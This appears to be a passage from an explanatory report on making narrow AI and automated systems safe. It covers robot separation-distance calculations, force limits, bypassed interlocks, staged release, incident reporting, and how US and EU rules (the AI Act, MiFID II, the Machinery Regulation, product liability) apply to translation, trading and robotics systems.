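Circuit breakers may work better if they are not triggered by a fixed price limit. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trade when volatility reaches a set level, which in its model reduces the side effects of a fixed price threshold. The E-mini safeguard of 2010 paused trading when waiting stop-loss orders threatened to move the price too far at once, rather than at a fixed daily limit.

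### How far apart must a person and a robot be?

Separation monitoring is meant to stop a robot before a person can reach it. A sensor, often a laser scanner, measures the distance to anything that approaches, and the robot must stop if this falls below a minimum. The formula for the minimum comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016. In its simplest form, with constant speeds, it is

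$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ is the time the robot needs to stop and $S_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) explain the remaining terms, which are margins, in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*. $C$ is how far part of the body can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

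Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Before margins, the minimum distance is

$$1.6 \times (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.94 \text{ metres}$$

If $C$ is 0.13 metres and each position error is 0.02 metres, the total is 1.11 metres.

In 2025 the international standards body ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations (ISO, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the separation formulas are now in a normative annex, so an installer who claims to meet the standard has to follow them.

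The case for separation monitoring depends more on this calculation than on injury statistics, so wrong inputs can make the monitoring fail. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the robot stops. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that people would move at only 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. In the example above, that assumption would reduce the minimum distance to 0.62 metres, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s could reach the robot while it was still moving.

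The main drawbacks are lost floor space and lost time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard monitoring causes unnecessary halts because it assumes that people move at a constant speed. One remedy is to slow the robot before it has to stop. With the same braking force, halving its speed halves its stopping time and quarters its stopping distance, which reduces the minimum distance in the example from 0.94 to 0.50 metres.

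*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robots that slow down steadily between an outer and an inner boundary, and proposes setting the boundaries from recordings of where people usually stand. Such recordings could leave out repairs, which are infrequent but especially dangerous.

### When the safeguard depends on AI after all

A laser scanner reacts the same way to a passing cart and a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from vehicles, so that the robot can keep working when a vehicle passes. But clothes and helmets hide some of the body's heat, and if the system mistook a person for a vehicle, it would let the robot come closer to that person.

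Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, used neural networks and a depth camera to locate a person working beside a robot that tightened screws on an engine block. With the best of four methods, the robot finished its task more than 15% faster than with a laser scanner. But the software did not detect a person at all in certain poses. The experiment involved only one person and one task, and they stress that their system is not certified for safety. A laser scanner works without having to recognise a person, so a factory that replaced it with this software would gain speed but lose that safeguard.

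Humanoid robots pose a related problem even with an ordinary sensor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. Engineers can use the longest stopping time they have measured, but they cannot certify that the next stop won't take longer.

### Force limits, fences and bypassed interlocks

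Some robots are allowed to touch people, but only gently. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the highest permitted speed as

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose the limit is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the body part has a mass of 40 kg. A 10 kg robot may then move at 0.63 m/s, and a 20 kg robot at 0.48 m/s.

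Force limits slow the work and require extra testing. Hartmann and colleagues expect the 2025 standard to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, because installers must now measure contact forces and pressures. They think separation monitoring or fences will often remain better for fast work. A force limit also doesn't protect people from a sharp tool, which can cut with very little force. ISO therefore applies the word "collaborative" to a whole application and never to a robot by itself.

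A fence with an interlocked gate works whatever the robot's speed or controller, but only while it is in use. In 2006 Germany's accident insurers estimated from a survey that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least temporarily. Workers usually have a practical reason, such as a jam that is hard to clear with the power off. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls the gradual departure from written procedures "practical drift" and warns that a good safety record encourages it. So punishing workers is unlikely to be enough. A slow manual mode that lets them see what they are doing removes much of the reason to bypass the gate.

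### Operating domains and staged release

An operating domain is a written statement of the conditions in which a system may run, such as certain languages, roads or kinds of document. Based on the Seattle results, a hospital might allow machine translation into Spanish but not into Somali. This would prevent many errors, but Somali-speaking families would have to wait for a professional translator.

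An operating domain protects people only if somebody enforces it. In March 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it there. The NTSB criticised this after the crash. It had already asked carmakers in 2017 to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

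A staged release limits the harm from faults that testing has missed. Suppose a product is used a million times a day and a fault harms someone once in every 10,000 uses. A full release would harm about 100 people on the first day. If the firm releases the product to 1% of users first, the fault will harm about one person a day, with a 95% chance of at least one case within three days. A staged release makes most users wait longer for the product, and it fails if nobody notices the harm, as often happens with a mistranslation.

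The study that measured how much Chicago's gunfire detector delayed responses to 911 calls appeared about six years after the last district received the system. The city would have benefited much more if it had compared response times before each expansion.

### Reporting incidents and contesting results

Arnold and Toner recommend that governments help companies share information about AI accidents and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they happen more often than accidents. In the earlier school bus example, reports of illegal passes would reveal the fault within weeks, probably long before a car hit a child.

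Aviation is the usual model for reporting faults and near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, with some protection from penalties. Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much the reports helped. Without such protection, a firm that reports a fault risks lawsuits and bad publicity.

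Reporting a fault helps only if someone corrects it, and correcting it in one place may not be enough. Knight's narrow repair after its 2011 loss did not prevent further problems, and neither did Waymo's first software change for school buses.

People can also correct errors by contesting decisions about themselves. They need to know that a machine was involved, see the evidence and reach someone who can change the result. The agency has to pay for staff to hear the cases, and people without money or legal help may never bring one.

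Successful appeals may not stop an error from recurring. From 2015, an Australian government program called Robodebt calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly across fortnights, which produced false debts for those with irregular work. A tribunal ruled against such debts in individual cases from 2017. The government did not appeal the rulings or change the program. It kept sending demands to people who had not complained, and stopped in late 2019, when it conceded a court case.

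## What do laws and standards require?

Robodebt ended because its debts had no basis in Australian welfare law; no law on AI played a part. Most binding rules on narrow systems likewise apply to hospitals, brokers or machine makers, whatever technology they use. The main exception is the EU AI Act, but its duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

### Machine translation in American hospitals

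Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. Failing to help patients who speak little English can count as discrimination by national origin. According to the National Health Law Program (2024), an American advocacy group, this is true even if the failure is unintentional.

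A US federal rule adopted in 2024, and in force in July 2026, requires a qualified human translator to review some machine translations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). The translator must review a translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions will nearly always meet at least one of these conditions.

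When the US health department, HHS, proposed the rule in 2022, it wrote that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Some systems have become much better, but the rule has no exception for them. A hospital must have its Spanish translations reviewed as well as its Somali ones, although the machine did far better in Spanish in the Seattle study. But without exceptions, nobody has to decide which systems are good enough, and the duty stays the same when a vendor replaces its model.

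Timing is a harder problem, because the Code of Federal Regulations also requires language services to be "accurate and timely". A hospital breaks the review rule if it hands out an unreviewed translation at discharge, but it may fail to be timely if it sends a reviewed one three days later. It can meet both duties by keeping a translator on call to correct the machine's draft.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination, so the review rule remains in place.

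The rule covers only healthcare. For foreign-language documents in immigration cases, the United States requires a translator to sign a statement that the translation is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate the document. This gives the translator a reason to check a machine's work, but it does not catch mistakes when an applicant uses an app to fill in an English form.

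### Limits on trading orders

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers who trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

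The rule applies equally to a neural network, an old function like Power Peg and a person at a keyboard. It was in force when Knight had its accident, but the SEC could only punish the firm afterwards. Knight's penalty was the first under the rule.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, has special rules for algorithmic trading. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that these rules apply whenever a computer sets an order's timing, price, quantity or any other detail except where to send it, even if a trader approves every order. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of each order, the number of messages they send, and how often a strategy can repeat itself without a check.

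ESMA had reviewed these controls after Citigroup's mistaken basket set off the European flash crash of May 2022, and found that firms' practices were "not always robust". Its briefing is not binding, but sets out how ESMA interprets binding rules. Under the briefing, a limit does not count as a "hard block" if a trader can override it. Firms must apply limits to the whole order as well as to the small orders that a program cuts it into. Limits on the small orders alone would not have stopped Knight's router.

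For programs that learn, ESMA recommends that firms consider a new test after retraining. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. For example, if weekly retraining makes a program's average order 2% larger each time, the average order after a year is $1.02^{52} \approx 2.8$ times as large.

These limits stop orders that are too large or too frequent, but they don't stop strategies that harm other investors. MiFID II also requires firms to ensure that their systems cannot be used for market abuse, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*. The EU bans orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply or demand, whatever the intent, while US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. A program that had learned to spoof would therefore be easier to act against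 in Europe. Programs that have only learned to hold back, like those in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, send no false orders and make no agreement, so it is hard to see which rule they would break.

### Robots at work

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, is voluntary. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for companies that install them. A factory can make the 2025 edition binding by writing it into a contract. In the EU, if the European Commission has published a reference to a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

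The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change this date. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", its control system must keep the machine within a defined task and movement space. The control system must also record data on safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. An outside body must assess any component that uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function.

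Bricher and Müller's software for locating people would perform such a function, but a learned controller that only chooses how to grip a box, behind a fence with an interlocked gate, would not. The distinction is sensible because the fence still protects people when the controller fails. But it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that finished learning before it left the factory, which can also fail to detect a person.

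Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding duties into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until July 2026, makers of AI-driven machines had expected to have to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Technical standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, but the regulation's general safety requirements still apply to machines with AI.

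The United States has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots. OSHA enforces general rules on lockout and machine guards, and every employer's duty to remove recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers. These rules fit the accident record well, since most of the deaths happened during maintenance. Enforcement is weaker, and inspectors often arrive only after an accident. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, both probably less than a large car plant loses when production stops for an hour.

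### The AI Act's high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The fields on this list include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

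The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system that only automates or optimises something does not qualify unless its failure creates a safety risk.

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and achieve suitable accuracy. They must also design each system so that human supervisors can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how much time supervisors should have for each case, although lack of time is one reason oversight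 fails.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is reasonable, because a developer cannot easily show "appropriate" accuracy until there is an agreed way to measure it.

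The sixteen-month delay can have lasting effects because systems first sold before the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells the first copy of an exam-marking program in November 2027, it can go on selling the same program for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were first sold before the duties began.

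Organisations that develop or use nearly any AI system, including a narrow one, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Since July 2026, the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Is a "narrow procedural task" a safe one?

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems whose use is on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk, including because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions, such as performing "a narrow procedural task" or only preparing for a later assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempt.

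The Act's introduction gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, which seems to describe a program that reads handwritten forms. It gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task. In the Afghan asylum case, an automated tool reportedly translated such a document and changed "I" to "we".

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Public offices use many programs that sort, index and copy documents, most of which do little harm. If each one needed a full risk assessment, officials might keep slower and less accurate methods. Their narrow output is also easier to check against the original document than a recommendation would be.

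But an official who receives typed text may not look at the original. Suppose a benefits office uses a handwriting recognition program only to copy numbers from 100,000 forms, and it gets the applicant's income wrong on 0.5% of them. If 250 of those 500 errors would change the decision, and officials notice 50 of the 250, the office will make 200 wrong decisions.

Narrowness is therefore good evidence that a system's behaviour is limited, but not that its mistakes are harmless. It would be better to ask what happens to a person when the output is wrong, and whether anyone is likely to notice. Article 6(3) opens with a similar test, based on significant risk and influence over decisions, but a system seems to pass automatically once it meets one of the four conditions. The Commission's guidelines on classification could settle this, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul,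 Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Developers decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. If they decide a system is not, they must write down their assessment before they sell the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment and can overrule it. They must also enter the system in a public EU database. The European Union shortened that entry in 2026 to reduce costs, partly by removing the developer's summary of why it considered the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders will find it harder to spot doubtful claims without that summary.

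### How the Act classifies the four kinds of system

Applied to the systems in the earlier sections, the category is surprisingly small:

| System and use | High-risk under the AI Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reader for postcodes or archives | No | The use is not listed |
| Reader for exam answers | Unclear | Marking is listed, but reading letters may be a "narrow procedural task" |
| Translation of discharge instructions | No | The use is not listed |
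| Translation of asylum papers for officials | Probably not | Examining claims is listed, but translation may count as preparatory |
| Trading program that learns | No | The use is not listed, as ESMA confirms |
| Learned robot component that detects people | Probably, but the duties will come through the Machinery Regulation | It performs a safety function |
| Learned robot controller behind a fence | Probably not | The fence protects people if the controller fails |
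| Self-driving car | Yes, but the duties will come through vehicle law | Cars have their own approval rules |

The Act probably does not cover programs that follow only rules written by people, such as Knight's router, Citigroup's order system and the Cambridge English marking software. The voice recognition software in the British visa scandal would probably have been classed as high-risk if the Act had applied to it.

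Some of these gaps matter little because another law fills them. Trading firms already have detailed duties under MiFID II, and a second set might add paperwork without preventing many accidents. The gap matters more for hospital translation. The AI Act has no equivalent of the American rule on human review, although general medical law in Europe still requires doctors to inform patients properly.

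### Who pays after an accident?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation from the makers of software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, whether running inside a robot or on a remote server, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

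An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Proving this could be almost impossible with a neural network, so courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

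A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence should rarely succeed for defects caused by distribution shift, because researchers have described that problem for many years.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. If a learned robot breaks a worker's arm, the worker can claim against its maker. If a translation app changes a dose and a patient falls ill, the patient probably can too. Courts may have to decide, though, whether the defect lies in the software or in the information it produced, because information alone is not a product. The directive does not cover a lost investment, a lower exam grade or a refused asylum claim, so people who suffer these have to use other laws, many of which require proof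 of fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays for a robot injury without proof of fault. In exchange, workers generally cannot sue their employer unless it acted deliberately or, in some states, nearly so. They can still sue the company that made or installed the robot.

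Compensation also depends on the victim knowing what happened. Someone whose hand is crushed by a robot knows what caused the injury, but a family that receives a fluent, wrong translation may never connect it with their child's return to hospital. Liability therefore gives robot makers a much stronger reason to be careful than it gives makers of translation systems.

### Should rules depend on computing power or on use?

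For general-purpose models, the AI Act also has rules based on computing power. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and $D$ the number of tokens in its training data. A purpose-built translator with a billion such numbers, trained on 100 billion tokens, needs about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is roughly one 17,000th of the threshold, and a digit reader needs far less.

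Supporters of such thresholds point out that a developer can calculate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, and that only a few companies reach the threshold. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so a rule based on use may come too late. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended computing power as a first filter that would pick out models for closer examination but not decide by itself what their developers must do.

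Sara Hooker argued in the same year that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changing, because better methods let smaller models do what only large ones could do before. Hoffmann makes a similar but untested claim that capability and harm are only weakly linked. A threshold based on computing power would also have missed the software that proposed nerve agents.

Rules based on use cover small systems and do not become outdated when the technology changes. The American review rule, for example, applies to both an old neural translator and the newest general-purpose model. But lawmakers have to anticipate the uses. No entry in Annex III clearly covers a gunfire detector like Chicago's, even though the list has a section on law enforcement. Such rules also place duties on thousands of hospitals, schools and small firms, many of which have no one who can test an AI system.

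The AI Act contains both approaches. Only the rules based on use apply to purpose-built narrow systems, but both kinds can apply when a hospital translates with a general-purpose model. The Act requires the model's developer to describe the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it. That general description will not include the error rate for discharge instructions translated into Somali, so the hospital or its supplier still has to measure it.
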